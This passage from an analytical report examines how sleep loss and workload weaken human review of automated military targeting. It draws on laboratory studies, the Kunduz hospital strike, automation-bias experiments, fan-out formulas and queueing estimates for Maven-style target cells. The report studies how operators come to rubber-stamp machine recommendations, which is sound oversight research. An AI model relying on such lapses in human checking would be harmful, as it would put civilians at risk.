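| Grouping shots tightly on a fixed target | Hitting targets that pop up at random, to under 10% of normal | 90 hours | Belenky and colleagues, 1994 |
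| Tracking and intercepting in a naval war game | Planning ahead and weighing costs against benefits | 30 hours or more | Harrison and Horne |
| Reading comprehension | Finding a target in a complicated picture | Two nights | Harrison and Horne |
| Critical reasoning about a written text | Running a simulated company, which went bankrupt or nearly so | 36 hours | Harrison and Horne |

Harrison and Horne argue that tired people can manage difficult problems if the problems are interesting and follow known rules, but do badly when something unexpected happens or when they have to revise a plan or ignore a distraction. The players of the business game kept repeating decisions that had worked earlier but no longer did. *Sleep Duration and Executive Function in Adults*, a later review, likewise concludes that people short of sleep fall back on habit.

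Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* describes a Washington State University experiment in which 26 adults learned by trial and error which numbers on a screen to respond to and which to ignore. They had less than a second for each number, and they won pretend money for correct responses and lost it for errors. Thirteen of them were tested during a 62-hour stretch without sleep. Both groups began to learn the right responses, but then the researchers reversed the rule without telling them. The rested people caught on within 8 to 16 numbers, while the sleep-deprived people had almost no success even after 40.

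Target approval can involve the same kind of reversal. An operator who has correctly approved a dozen trucks as targets on one road has learned to treat trucks there as hostile. If refugees start using the road, she has to notice that her rule no longer works, and the only evidence may be one odd detail in the video.

Honn and colleagues gave people a similar task with arrows. In a third of the trials, a second arrow appeared and reversed the correct answer. After each mistake, the program made this change easier to catch. In one version, this was meant to keep errors at about 4 per cent, but sleep-deprived people still made more errors than rested people. This study also took place at Washington State University, with 26 adults, 13 of them awake for 62 hours. The matching numbers suggest that the two studies used the same volunteers. If so, their results are not independent.

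Other laboratories have found related problems, however. In *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, sleep-deprived people made poorer use of negative feedback about their choices. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* suggests that several nights of short sleep have a narrower effect, with people still responding to rewards but putting less effort into combining feedback over time. *Errors and Action Monitoring* describes a possible cause. After one sleepless night, a brain signal that normally follows an error was weaker, even in easy trials where people made no more errors than usual.

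Harrison and Horne also cite experiments in which sleep-deprived witnesses were more open to leading remarks and changed their accounts more readily after criticism. That could matter when a target description passes through several tired people before anyone fires.

These volunteers' wrong answers could not kill anyone. The results might exaggerate the danger, because soldiers in a real battle are more motivated, and motivation partly offsets sleep loss. They might also understate it, because a rested laboratory group does not face fear, noise or injured colleagues. The samples are too small to show how large the effect would be in war or how much it varies between people.

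### The artillery teams and the hospital

In 1977, US Army researchers recruited four teams of five men, aged 18 to 24, from the 82nd Airborne Division for a study in which their whole job was processing targets. *Artillery Teams in Simulated Sustained Combat*, by Banderet, Stokes and colleagues, describes the setup. The men worked in a tent inside a climate-controlled chamber, where they took requests for fire by radio, plotted targets on charts and calculated how to point the guns. The researchers scripted matching demands into every six-hour block of the simulated battle so they could compare early performance with late.

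Two teams expected to work for as long as 86 hours. One gave up after 48 hours, at 7 a.m., and the other after 45, at 4 a.m. The other two teams each worked two 38-hour spells with a long rest between them. They completed both spells with much less decline, although one man dropped out.

All four teams generally stayed accurate on urgent requests for new targets, although three became more than a third slower at the follow-up corrections. They neglected work that nobody was waiting for. Each team was supposed to prepare data for targets it might have to hit later and update those data when the weather changed. Over the first 36 hours, one of the two teams facing the longer run missed all of its weather updates and the other missed 86 per cent, while the remaining teams missed 12 and 36 per cent. In one of the struggling teams, the radio operator did not decode about 30 per cent of reports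 on unit positions at the start and about 80 per cent by the end. *Simulated, Sustained-Combat Operations in the Field Artillery Fire Direction Center (FDC)*, an earlier account by Banderet, Stokes and colleagues, reports that both teams that gave up had made errors that "endangered" friendly troops in the simulation.

This is useful evidence about real teams, but it covers only four, with no rested team for comparison. The two that gave up were also less skilled at the start, so fatigue may not explain all of the difference.

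The study is often cited for a more dramatic result. In their 1994 chapter, Belenky and colleagues write that the investigators sometimes called for fire on a target such as a hospital. The teams at first checked their map and questioned the request, but later, with the map out of date, they fired without hesitation. The chapter cites the 1981 paper by Banderet and colleagues for this, but neither that paper nor the earlier account mentions a hospital. The closest passage in the 1981 paper describes nearly the opposite behavior. The officer of the least experienced team kept checking for targets in restricted areas until he agreed with his sergeant that the men were finished.

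In an intermediate version of the story, in the 1987 review, the teams stopped updating their maps and targets became "simply grid coordinates", but no hospital is mentioned. The undecoded position reports partly support this version, at least for one team. The hospital appears in the story seven years later. The hospital incident may still have happened, because Walter Reed, where Belenky worked, took part in the study and the 1981 paper leaves out Walter Reed's data. But without a count of how many such requests the teams received and how many they questioned, the story is an anecdote, not a measured effect of sleep loss.

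The soldiers in Smith's experiment made more errors after a night of little sleep, but they did not completely lose the ability to tell innocent people from enemies. A popular account, StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2005), goes further and claims, without naming its source, that special operations troops "totally lost" that ability after about 24 hours awake.

Belenky and colleagues have firmer evidence from a 1991 Gulf War case, because Belenky interviewed the soldiers involved. The crews of six American Bradley fighting vehicles had stopped in a line after more than 48 hours of brief, broken sleep. At about 1 a.m. an Iraqi column ran into them. During the fight, one or two Bradleys on the right destroyed two on the left, whose crews escaped unhurt. The gunners aimed well, but they thought they were firing forward when they were firing along their own line. This fits the laboratory findings,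 although a night battle at close range can confuse rested crews too.

### The Kunduz hospital strike

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about 29 minutes, killing at least 30 people. The intended target was a building some 400 metres away that Afghan forces believed insurgents were holding. Major General William Hickman completed the American investigation that November, and the military later released it as U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016). General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, summarised the findings in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015). He said that human error was the main cause, that process and equipment failures made it worse, and that fatigue and a high operational tempo contributed.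 CENTCOM, the US command responsible for the region, gave the same explanation.

Much had gone wrong before the crew saw the hospital. The aircraft took off 69 minutes early to help troops under attack, so the crew left without a normal briefing or the list of sites they must not strike. In flight, an electronic failure stopped them from sending video or messages. They then moved about eight miles away because they believed someone had fired a missile at them, and their sensors were less accurate at that distance. When they entered the correct coordinates for the target, the system pointed to an open field. The crew then picked the nearest large building, the hospital, which roughly matched the description they had.

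Once the aircraft returned to its usual orbit, the same coordinates pointed to the right building, but the crew stayed fixed on the one they had chosen, even though they had seen no hostile activity there. A minute before firing, they gave the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram, where staff had the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it. MSF telephoned 12 minutes into the attack, and the headquarters took another 17 minutes to understand what was happening.

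Campbell did not say which of these errors fatigue had caused, or whose fatigue he meant. He described only the special operations troops on the ground as having fought for nearly five days and nights. Their commander could not see the building when he requested the strike, and he relied mainly on information from Afghan partners. Campbell gave no sleep figures for the aircrew, who kept the wrong building as their target, or for the staff at Bagram, who did not notice the match.

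The aircrew didn't change their minds, much as sleep-deprived people didn't in the Washington State experiment. But rested people also stick to first impressions, and a rested crew with no no-strike list, no video link and poor sensor data might have made the same mistake. As with the destroyer collisions, nobody can say how much fatigue contributed. Campbell also blamed the lack of a single system for checking proposed targets against the no-strike list. Software could have compared the coordinates in seconds, however tired the staff were, but someone would still have had to notice its warning and stop the attack.

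## Do tired operators check the machine less?

When software recommends a target or warns about one, the operator still has to decide whether to check for herself. Many people assume that a tired operator won't, because accepting a recommendation takes one click, while checking it takes effort that is harder to make when tired. If so, fatigue should strengthen automation bias and lead to more commission errors, in which an operator acts on a wrong recommendation.

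Some evidence suggests that tired operators check the machine less. In earlier experiments, people who supervised an automated system after a night without sleep looked at less information and used easier strategies. But experiments that gave tired people a fallible decision aid have not found that they accept more of its mistakes than rested people do, and one found that they accepted fewer.

### A night shift on a simulated spacecraft

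In an experiment published in 2011, psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology asked 32 engineering students to look after a simulated life-support system that normally ran by itself. When something broke, such as an oxygen valve, an alarm came on and a software aid named the cause. The students could order the repair at once or first compare the diagnosis with tank levels, flow readings and graphs. The display hid each reading until a student clicked on it, then showed it for ten seconds, so the researchers knew which readings each student had opened before acting.

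Half the students had an aid that gave only a diagnosis. The other half had one that also carried out the repair and adjustments once they confirmed it. As side tasks, all the students recorded the carbon dioxide level every minute and confirmed a radio link by clicking an icon whenever it appeared.

Each student worked one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students did the night session first. The aid was available for the middle three of five 40-minute blocks. The researchers had told the students that it was reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses. Over the two sessions it gave 36 correct diagnoses in a row, and then a wrong one.

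The students checked more at night. They opened 97 per cent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92 per cent by day, and took 22.7 seconds to order a repair, compared with 19.6 by day. Seven of the 16 students who saw the wrong diagnosis by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who saw it at night.

The aid could mislead each student only once, so the error comparison is between two small groups, not the same people tired and rested. If the time of day made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 4 per cent of the time (exact test). One more error at night would have raised that to 11 per cent. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that one lost night did not make these students more gullible, but weak evidence that it made them less so. The checking figures are more reliable because they compare each student tired and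 rested, though the differences are small.

The students were also only moderately impaired. They rated their sleepiness at 4.7 on a seven-point scale, up from 2.4 during the day, and their average reaction time rose by 16 milliseconds, or about 5 per cent. They had lost one night's sleep, whereas some service members sleep too little for months.

### Protecting the main task

The Berlin researchers had reason to expect less checking at night. They were working from psychologist Robert Hockey's compensatory control model, which describes how people manage effort under strain. When tired people's performance starts to slip, they can either try harder or lower their aims. According to Hockey, they usually try harder at whatever they consider most important and let the rest go. They also look for easier ways to get the main job done. From outside, performance on the main task looks unaffected,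 and the strain appears in the side tasks and in how exhausted people feel.

In the Berlin study, students diagnosed faults as accurately at night as by day, but they reported more effort. By day, the aid freed them to respond faster to the radio icon. At night, their responses slowed as the session went on, even with the aid. They still completed the other side task, recording carbon dioxide levels, on time.

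The artillery teams in the 1977 study behaved similarly: they stayed accurate on urgent fire requests but neglected the weather updates that nobody was waiting for.

It is unclear from the model whether checking a machine is part of the main task or a secondary one. The researchers thought sleepy students might save effort by checking less, but the students seem to have treated checking as part of diagnosing the fault correctly. The model fits either result, so it is more useful for explaining tired people's behavior afterward than for predicting it.

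The model suggests asking what operators in a military unit believe their main job is. The Berlin students had instructions to verify, and no superior was counting their repairs. In a targeting cell whose commander wants a certain number of approvals per shift, tired operators may keep up the approvals and drop the checking. This is an inference from the model, since none of the students worked to a quota.

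The researchers also suggest that the Berlin students may have checked more to keep themselves awake. If they did, the effect may appear only when people have little else to do, because the students spent most of the session waiting for the next alarm.

### Looking without noticing

More checking doesn't always mean fewer errors. In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues used the same simulator to test 49 people at Colorado State University, some at 5 a.m. and others at 5 p.m. They kept nobody awake overnight, so they were testing the effect of the body clock separately from lost sleep.

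The early group again inspected the system more often. When the aid first gave a wrong diagnosis, they took more steps to test it than they had when its diagnoses were correct, whereas the afternoon group took no more than before. Even so, only about 17 per cent of repairs for that fault were right, with no significant difference between the groups. When the aid's advice had been correct, 89 per cent of repairs were right.

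Training may explain why the extra checking helped in Berlin and not in Colorado. The Berlin students practiced for four hours and then had to pass a test, while the Colorado participants learned the simulator from slides in 30 to 40 minutes. An operator with little training can open every relevant reading and still not realize that the readings contradict the aid.

Even well-trained people can look at readings that contradict an automated aid and still follow it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 42 students used one of three aids on the same simulator, and none were deprived of sleep. Eighteen of them followed a wrong diagnosis, although 11 of those 18 had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on the readings that contradicted the diagnosis, while those who missed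 it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Another 14 students worked without an aid, and 13 of them identified the same fault correctly.

For military oversight, this is at least as worrying as skipped checks, because those 11 students would appear in a log to have done everything right. None of these experiments directly measured how much tired people absorb from what they open. Sleep loss causes lapses of attention, so a tired operator probably checks items less well than the number she opened would suggest.

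### Sonar operators awake for 24 hours

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, recruited 41 active-duty military personnel with formal training in finding threats on the sea floor. They analysed results only from the 36 who they could confirm had stayed awake for the full 24 hours.

Each person searched sonar images at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. Each set of images contained five objects of the type they had orders to find and five of two other types. In three of the four sessions, software drew a dashed circle around possible targets, and the operator had to accept or reject each one. The software missed some targets and circled some harmless objects. The researchers don't disclose how often, for security reasons, but the software's behaviour stayed the same throughout.

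| With machine cues | Alert | After midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong cues accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Correct cues rejected | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Match between confidence and accuracy | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the cues (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Minutes to finish | 103 | 84 | 73 |

Operators accepted slightly fewer wrong cues when tired than when alert, but the data were too noisy to show whether the difference was real. Their trust in the software declined, which repeated use may explain as well as fatigue does, but they went on using the cues much as before. An operator's opinion of a system is therefore a poor guide to how carefully she checks it.

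The change in confidence may matter more in practice. The operators rated their confidence in each call from 1 to 5. The fourth row of the table gives roughly the chance that a correct call was rated higher than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that the ratings did not distinguish between them. This score fell because tired operators raised their average rating for false alarms from 2.1 to 2.5, while their confidence in correct calls did not change. In real missions, the Navy uses these ratings to help decide what to send to investigate or neutralise an object. A tired operator may report a false alarm with more confidence than she would when alert.

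The experiment can't show whether the cues protected the operators from fatigue, because nobody searched without cues after midnight. Each operator did one session without cues, on the first morning or evening, while still alert. In that session they found 79 per cent of the targets, the same as with cues. Smith and colleagues think that expertise and practice kept performance up, because operators in their earlier study had also coped with a night awake without cues.

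Practice also makes the other results harder to interpret, because the sessions in which operators were most tired always came last. Any improvement from practice could have hidden a decline from fatigue. The operators may have finished faster because they had become better at searching, or because they wanted to go home. They also worked alone in a soundproof booth, with up to three hours for each search and nothing else to attend to.

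### When other work competes

Operators at war seldom have only one task. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes the classic experiment on this, by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues in 1993. People who weren't pilots steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while automation monitored the engines, and they had to step in whenever the automation missed a fault. When people monitored the engines themselves, they detected more than 70 per cent of faults. When automation did the monitoring and they also had the other two tasks, they caught far fewer of the faults it missed. This drop did not occur when watching the automation was their only task.

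*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, likewise concludes that operators become complacent when manual tasks compete with an automated one for their attention. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, note that researchers have found complacency in experts as well as novices, and that it is worst when the automation is highly and consistently reliable.

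They also point out that neglecting a reliable machine can be a sensible choice. Suppose an operator takes 23 seconds to check each recommendation, about as long as the Berlin students took at night, and the software is right 98 times in 100. Checking 100 recommendations takes her 38 minutes, of which more than 37 are spent confirming correct answers. If she skips the checks, she can spend that time on work that other people are waiting for, and she may not learn about the two errors until much later, if at all.

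The two lines of research are compatible if people under strain protect the task that seems to need them most. In the Berlin study, an alarm signalled when the students had to act, and diagnosis was their main task. In Parasuraman's experiment, the aircraft would drift if nobody steered it, while the engines appeared to need no attention.

Clegg and colleagues came closest to testing fatigue and competing work together. In a second task, participants steered, managed fuel, answered radio calls and watched for warning signals all at once. They did most of this as well at 5 a.m. as at 5 p.m. The exception was a red warning light that they tended to treat as their lowest priority. They noticed it 85 per cent of the time in the afternoon but only 64 per cent in the early morning, and the gap appeared only when the steering was difficult. This was one significant result among many comparisons,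 so it could be a fluke, but both theories would predict it.

A busy operator may also stop responding to the machine. In a simulated drone task that Smith and colleagues cite, people responded more slowly and less accurately to alerts from a system that gave many false alarms. Ignoring alerts is the opposite of automation bias, but it also defeats oversight because the operator doesn't check the true alerts either.

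Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, think both failures could occur on submarines. They imagine a fire control technician who reviews AI-generated alerts about a network of nearly a thousand devices, in addition to tracking nearby vessels and helping plan the use of weapons. Some alerts would concern real intrusions, while others would result from how the system was installed and would never clear. An overloaded technician might ignore the display or approve whatever the AI proposed. The workload would peak in shallow, crowded waters, where an intrusion could also do the most harm.

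Conklin and colleagues propose estimating workload from data the submarine already records, such as its depth, the number of nearby vessels and how often it has manoeuvred in the past hour. When workload is high, the software would handle more of the minor alerts. They acknowledge that this could get the technician into the habit of approving the rest without checking them, so they would require occasional reviews by a person. They have not tested the design on crews, and they call its central claim, that such data can predict when people review badly, "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result".

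### Taking over when the machine stops

Jamming, damage or a software fault can force an operator to do by hand what the machine has been doing all night. In a mild version of this, the students in the Berlin night experiment lost their aid for the final block.

While the aids worked, the more automated one did more to offset tiredness. Students who had it diagnosed faults as quickly at night as by day, whereas those with the diagnosis-only aid were slower at night at first. Once the aids were gone, students who had relied on the more automated one had much more trouble at night than by day, and the others did not. The statistical support for this last finding is marginal, because the result for speed of diagnosis is right at the usual threshold for significance and the result for keeping oxygen in range falls short of it.

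Manzey and colleagues found a weaker version of the same problem without sleep loss. After two hours with an aid, students who had used the less automated versions controlled the oxygen better by hand than at the start, presumably because of practice, while those who had used the most automated version did slightly worse.

Two hours is too short to forget a skill, so these students had probably lost track of the system's state. Gouraud and colleagues call this being out of the loop. A person who has only been watching may be slow to notice a failure, or may notice it without understanding what it means or what will happen next. In one study they describe, air traffic controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at spotting aircraft on conflicting paths. In another, pilots in a simulator were more likely to let their minds wander when the automation did more and left them with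 nothing to do.

Manual skill can also fade over longer periods. The problem is worse in depleted units that have cancelled training, because operators whose software does the routine work every night get no practice on the job either. While the software keeps a tired crew going, it may be hard to see how little the crew could do without it.

### What raises and lowers checking

A single answer about tired operators would be misleading because the experiments differ in so many ways. It is more useful to look at each condition separately.

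| Condition | Effect on checking | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One night awake, a clear main task and an alarm that prompts each check | Slightly more | Berlin night experiment, 32 students |
| One night awake, trained specialists and no interruptions | No rise in wrong cues accepted | Smith and colleagues, 36 personnel |
| Manual tasks that compete for attention | Less | Parasuraman's experiment and the 2010 review |
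| Early morning and a difficult competing task | Less for the lowest-priority signal | Clegg and colleagues, one signal |
| Checks that take many steps | Less complete | Manzey and colleagues, 42 students |
| Having seen the aid fail in training | More | Earlier studies that Manzey and colleagues describe |

Designers and trainers have some control over the last two conditions. Students in the 2012 experiment completed 98 per cent of the checking steps for the simplest faults but 91 per cent for the most complicated, where they had to adjust the system to be sure of the cause. Most of that drop came from students with the most automated aid, who tended to look at the readings and skip the adjustments. Confirming that a building is not a clinic can take several steps across different databases, so it is the kind of check people are likely to leave unfinished.

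Military units can seldom choose the other conditions, and in war the bad ones tend to occur together. When a crew member is missing, someone else has to answer the radio or watch the second screen. Understaffing therefore gives operators competing tasks, which lead people to monitor machines less. The evidence that competing tasks reduce monitoring is stronger than the evidence that sleep loss alone makes operators accept more wrong advice.

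None of these experiments combined weeks of short sleep, several urgent tasks and a wrong target. A crew under those conditions may well check the machine less than a rested crew with a single task, but this prediction combines separate findings, and the size of the effect is unknown.

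## How many machines or targets can one person supervise?

Militaries that are short of people hope AI will let each person supervise more machines or judge more targets. The best-known evidence that it can comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which began testing AI targeting software, the Maven Smart System, in its Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2020. The software highlights possible targets in satellite images and other data, then routes each one to the people who select, approve and strike it. With it, about 20 people reportedly did work that had taken about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and a planner who relied on that ratio alone could cut a targeting staff by 99 per cent.

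### Where the 20 and the 2,000 come from

Probasco (2024) writes in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the corps matched the performance of the 2003 war's "time-critical targeting cell" with roughly 20 people, whereas the earlier cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". She had interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise. She gives no source for the 2,000 figure and doesn't say whether performance means speed, accuracy or the number of targets.

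The 2003 cell was much smaller. Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force article written during the war, describes a 25-person team. It worked inside the Combined Air Operations Center, the headquarters that ran the air campaign, and consulted other planners there before each attack. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a collection of statistics on the war, lists 672 staff at the centre before the invasion and 1,966 on 21 March 2003, so the figure of 2,000 is probably a count of everyone there.

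The centre as a whole handled much more than strikes on short-notice targets. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days that the statistics cover, including transport, refuelling and surveillance flights. They flew 842 missions to strike time-sensitive and other short-notice targets, or about 28 a day.

Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* (2026), a critical essay on Maven, takes the 2,000 to be everyone who worked on targeting across the theatre. C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, noted that the 2003 staff had covered a wide area and many targets. On any of these readings, the claim compares a small cell with a much larger organisation. Comparing only the two cells would give 20 people against 25.

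Maven may still save a lot of work. Artificial Bureaucracy says that before Maven, operators used eight or nine separate systems and moved data between them by hand. The 25 people in 2003 also relied on colleagues elsewhere in the centre, so the corps's 20 may have covered work that once took many more than 25. Measuring the saving would require counting the hours that both teams and their supporting staff spent on similar targets, which Probasco does not do.

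The setting also differed, since Scarlet Dragon is an exercise that moves from simulations to live fire at practice targets. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) describes how the 2003 team had to estimate the risk to civilians before each strike and work out how to reduce it. A team can rehearse that step in an exercise, but a mistake there kills nobody and may never be noticed.

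The staff of the 2003 centre had nearly tripled by the start of the invasion, and only about 43 per cent of them had formal training for work in such a centre.

The claim has since become simpler and stronger. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write that the 2003 work "required" 2,000 people, and they suggest that AI could improve ammunition supply and the planning of air missions on the same scale. They also report that the first Maven test, in 2020, did not go especially well. They warn that when software moves information quickly, leaders may underestimate how many people and how much time the remaining judgements need, and that cutting staff as a result could leave a military less able to cope if the software fails.

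Army leaders hope that Maven will help units make 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. Artificial Bureaucracy calculates that this is one decision every 3.6 seconds, or 72 seconds of one person's time per decision in a cell of 20. If two people look at each target, they get 36 seconds each, and if five of the 20 are eating, sleeping or answering the radio, the 72 seconds fall to 54. Few of these decisions could be strikes, since even the 6,000 targets that US forces reportedly hit in the first three weeks of the 2026 Iran war average about 12 an hour.

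### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers have a formula for how many machines one person can supervise at once, a number they call fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with the machine, and waiting time is how long the machine waits before the operator notices and turns to it.

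Suppose a drone can search for 120 seconds before it needs a decision, and each decision takes the operator 30 seconds. If she always responds at once, she can deal with four other drones while the first one searches, so her fan-out, the number of drones she can supervise, is 5. *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) derives the same rule for a person controlling robot arms, and explains that the extra one is the robot that person is handling at that moment.

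Now suppose she is tired, so each decision takes 40 seconds and each drone waits 20 seconds before she notices it. Her fan-out falls to 120 ÷ 60 + 1, or 3. She can supervise two fewer drones than before, even though the drones are just as capable.

The 2020 review *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* expresses the same idea as the share of the operator's time that one machine takes up. In the example of the rested operator, each drone needs 30 seconds out of every 150, or 20 per cent of her time, so five drones take up all of it. The review also notes that researchers measure neglect in several ways, such as how long a machine runs without intervention or how long before its performance falls below expectations. The choice of measure can greatly change the answer. A drone that flies safely for ten minutes without help might start following the wrong vehicle in the first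 minute, so an operator who can keep 20 drones in the air may be able to check the targets of only two.

Fan-out is a poor staffing target because an operator supervising that many machines has no spare time. In the robot-arm study, the researchers wanted to keep the person busy because every demonstration she gave was useful training data, and they could adjust the calculation to allow for breaks. But a drone operator with five drones has no time for a radio call or a second look at a doubtful target. With four, she is busy for 120 seconds out of every 150, which leaves a fifth of her time free.

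The formula also assumes that the drones need her one after another. In war they may all need her at once, for example when an enemy jams the whole group. The fifth drone then waits two minutes if she spends 30 seconds on each of the other four, or 2 minutes and 40 seconds if she spends 40. Waiting time depends on how many drones are ahead in the queue, so researchers can't use a figure measured with three drones to predict what will happen with ten.

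### Experiments with several robots

*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an early study by Olsen and Wood in which people sent simulated robots to search an area. Adding robots helped, but beyond about eight, each extra one helped less and less. Olsen and Wood suspected that the limit depended heavily on the task, and other researchers found that it also depends on the interface's design.

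In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested six professional drone pilots with fleets of up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots wore headsets that showed a miniature three-dimensional model of the site, with the drones, their routes and any warnings marked on it. They could fly one drone by hand while the others continued on their own, avoiding each other and returning home if their batteries ran low. The pilots could supervise 5 to 10 drones and still understand what the fleet was doing. With more drones, their mental load rose and they began to wait for problems instead of following each drone's progress.

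Conditions were favourable, with experienced pilots, a stable site, routes planned in advance and no one trying to deceive or shoot down the drones. Six people are also too few to set a precise limit, but the result still shows how supervision changes as the fleet grows. A pilot who waits for alerts can keep 15 drones flying, but she depends on the software to detect problems. If a drone identifies the wrong building with high confidence, there may be no alert.

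Concentrating on one drone can also make a person lose track of the others. An early version of the display automatically zoomed in on the selected drone and followed it. Pilots told Xu and colleagues that this disrupted their awareness of the wider mission, so the team replaced it with a gentler movement. A military operator who takes over one drone for a difficult attack may also lose track of the rest of her fleet.

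Commanding a swarm as a group is one way around these limits. If a single instruction moves every robot, a larger swarm need not mean more work, and *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* reports that performance on some tasks did not level off as the swarm grew. However, an operator who directs 100 drones as a group is not checking 100 targets. She may see that the swarm has reached the right village without noticing that two of its drones are following a bus.

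In *War Elephants*, Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024) propose that teams of specialists watch for patterns in how autonomous weapons behave, much as handlers learned to read their elephants. They warn that a swarm that loses communications or some of its drones may become erratic and attack the wrong targets. They argue from historical analogy and present no trial of such a team. The analogy also gives little support for putting one person in charge of many weapons, because a war elephant worked best in a close partnership with its own handler.

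### A queue of target proposals

Fan-out is a useful measure when the same drones repeatedly need one operator's attention. For a cell that reviews proposed targets, it is easier to count the proposals and the working minutes available to review them.

Suppose software sends a cell 60 proposals an hour, and a proper review of each takes 10 minutes. That makes 600 minutes of work an hour. Twelve reviewers have 720 minutes between them, so incoming tasks take up 83 per cent of their available working time, a share called utilisation.

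If three reviewers leave, the other nine can handle 54 proposals an hour, and the backlog grows by 6 an hour. If fatigue also stretches each review to 12 minutes, they can handle 45 an hour, and the backlog grows by 15. At that rate, 180 proposals are waiting after a 12-hour shift. A new proposal at the back of the queue would wait four hours. By then, a truck has probably moved, and a family may have entered the building.

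Fatigue can cause trouble even if nobody leaves. The following table keeps all 12 reviewers in place and makes them gradually slower.

| Average review | Utilisation | Average wait before review | Time to clear 10 extra proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 83% | 2 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 11 minutes | 92% | 8 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 11.5 minutes | 96% | 19 minutes | 3 hours 50 minutes |
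| 11.9 minutes | 99% | Nearly 2 hours | About 20 hours |
| 12 minutes | 100% | Grows without limit | Never |

The waits are long-run averages from a standard queueing formula. It assumes that proposals arrive at random, that most reviews are fairly short but a few are very long, and that everyone works from a single queue. Real arrivals may well be more uneven, which would make the waits longer.

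Delay climbs so steeply because a crew can reduce a backlog only with its spare capacity. At 10 minutes a review, the 12 reviewers can handle 72 proposals an hour, 12 more than arrive. At 11.9 minutes, they can handle only half a proposal an hour more than arrive, so the effects of a brief rush last most of a day. Quiet spells don't make up for this, because a reviewer who is idle at 2 a.m. can't save those minutes for the ten proposals that arrive at 3 a.m.

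A staffing plan that keeps everyone busy therefore looks efficient until work slows slightly. A slowdown from 10 to 11 minutes adds about six minutes to the average wait, while a smaller one from 11.5 to 11.9 minutes adds more than an hour and a half.

### How a crew makes the backlog disappear

A commander with nine tired reviewers can ask for more people, have the software send fewer proposals, or accept the delay. In war, no one else may be available, fewer proposals may mean letting real threats go, and her superiors can see a growing backlog. The remaining option is to shorten the reviews. To get back to 83 per cent utilisation, the nine reviewers would have to finish each review in 7.5 minutes. A tired reviewer who needs 12 minutes for a proper check would have to skip more than a third of it.

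The cell's records would show few signs of this, because nine reviewers now clear 60 proposals an hour, as the full crew did. Reviewers who see the queue growing can each drop a step without being ordered to, probably one of the long checks across several databases that people in the automation experiments tended to leave unfinished.

There are signs that military crews do this, but nobody knows how often. Journalist Katrina Manson, author of a book on Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) about an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as targets appeared, with little idea why the software had chosen them. She also said that Maven's capacity had risen from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 with the addition of language models. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that time pressure makes it harder for officers to double-check information, and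 that they may assume the software has already done so. Journalists have also reported very short reviews of targets in Gaza.

Shorter reviews aren't always worse. If a reviewer spends five of her 12 minutes copying coordinates between systems, software that does the copying can cut the review to seven minutes and leave her as much time to judge the proposal. This is the best argument for Maven. A commander can't tell from average review times alone whether it holds, but could test it by planting wrong proposals in the queue before and after the change and comparing how many the reviewers catch.

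She could also openly allocate more review time to risky proposals. At 83 per cent utilisation, nine reviewers have 450 minutes of review time an hour. If they give 20 risky proposals the full 12 minutes each, the other 40 get just over five minutes each. This works only if somebody can tell in advance which proposals are risky, and the Kunduz crew did not know that the building they had chosen was a hospital. With a minimum review time, the proposals that reviewers had no time for would at least form a backlog that the commander can see.

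Evidence from the 2003 air operations centre also gives some support to slower review. Artificial Bureaucracy recounts a study of the centre's time-sensitive targeting by Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe, who found that British officers in charge reconsidered risks more methodically than their American counterparts. The shifts they led had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant harm to civilians or civilian property. The British also worked under tighter rules, and their shifts may have handled different targets, so the extra time may not explain these results.

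### When little happens

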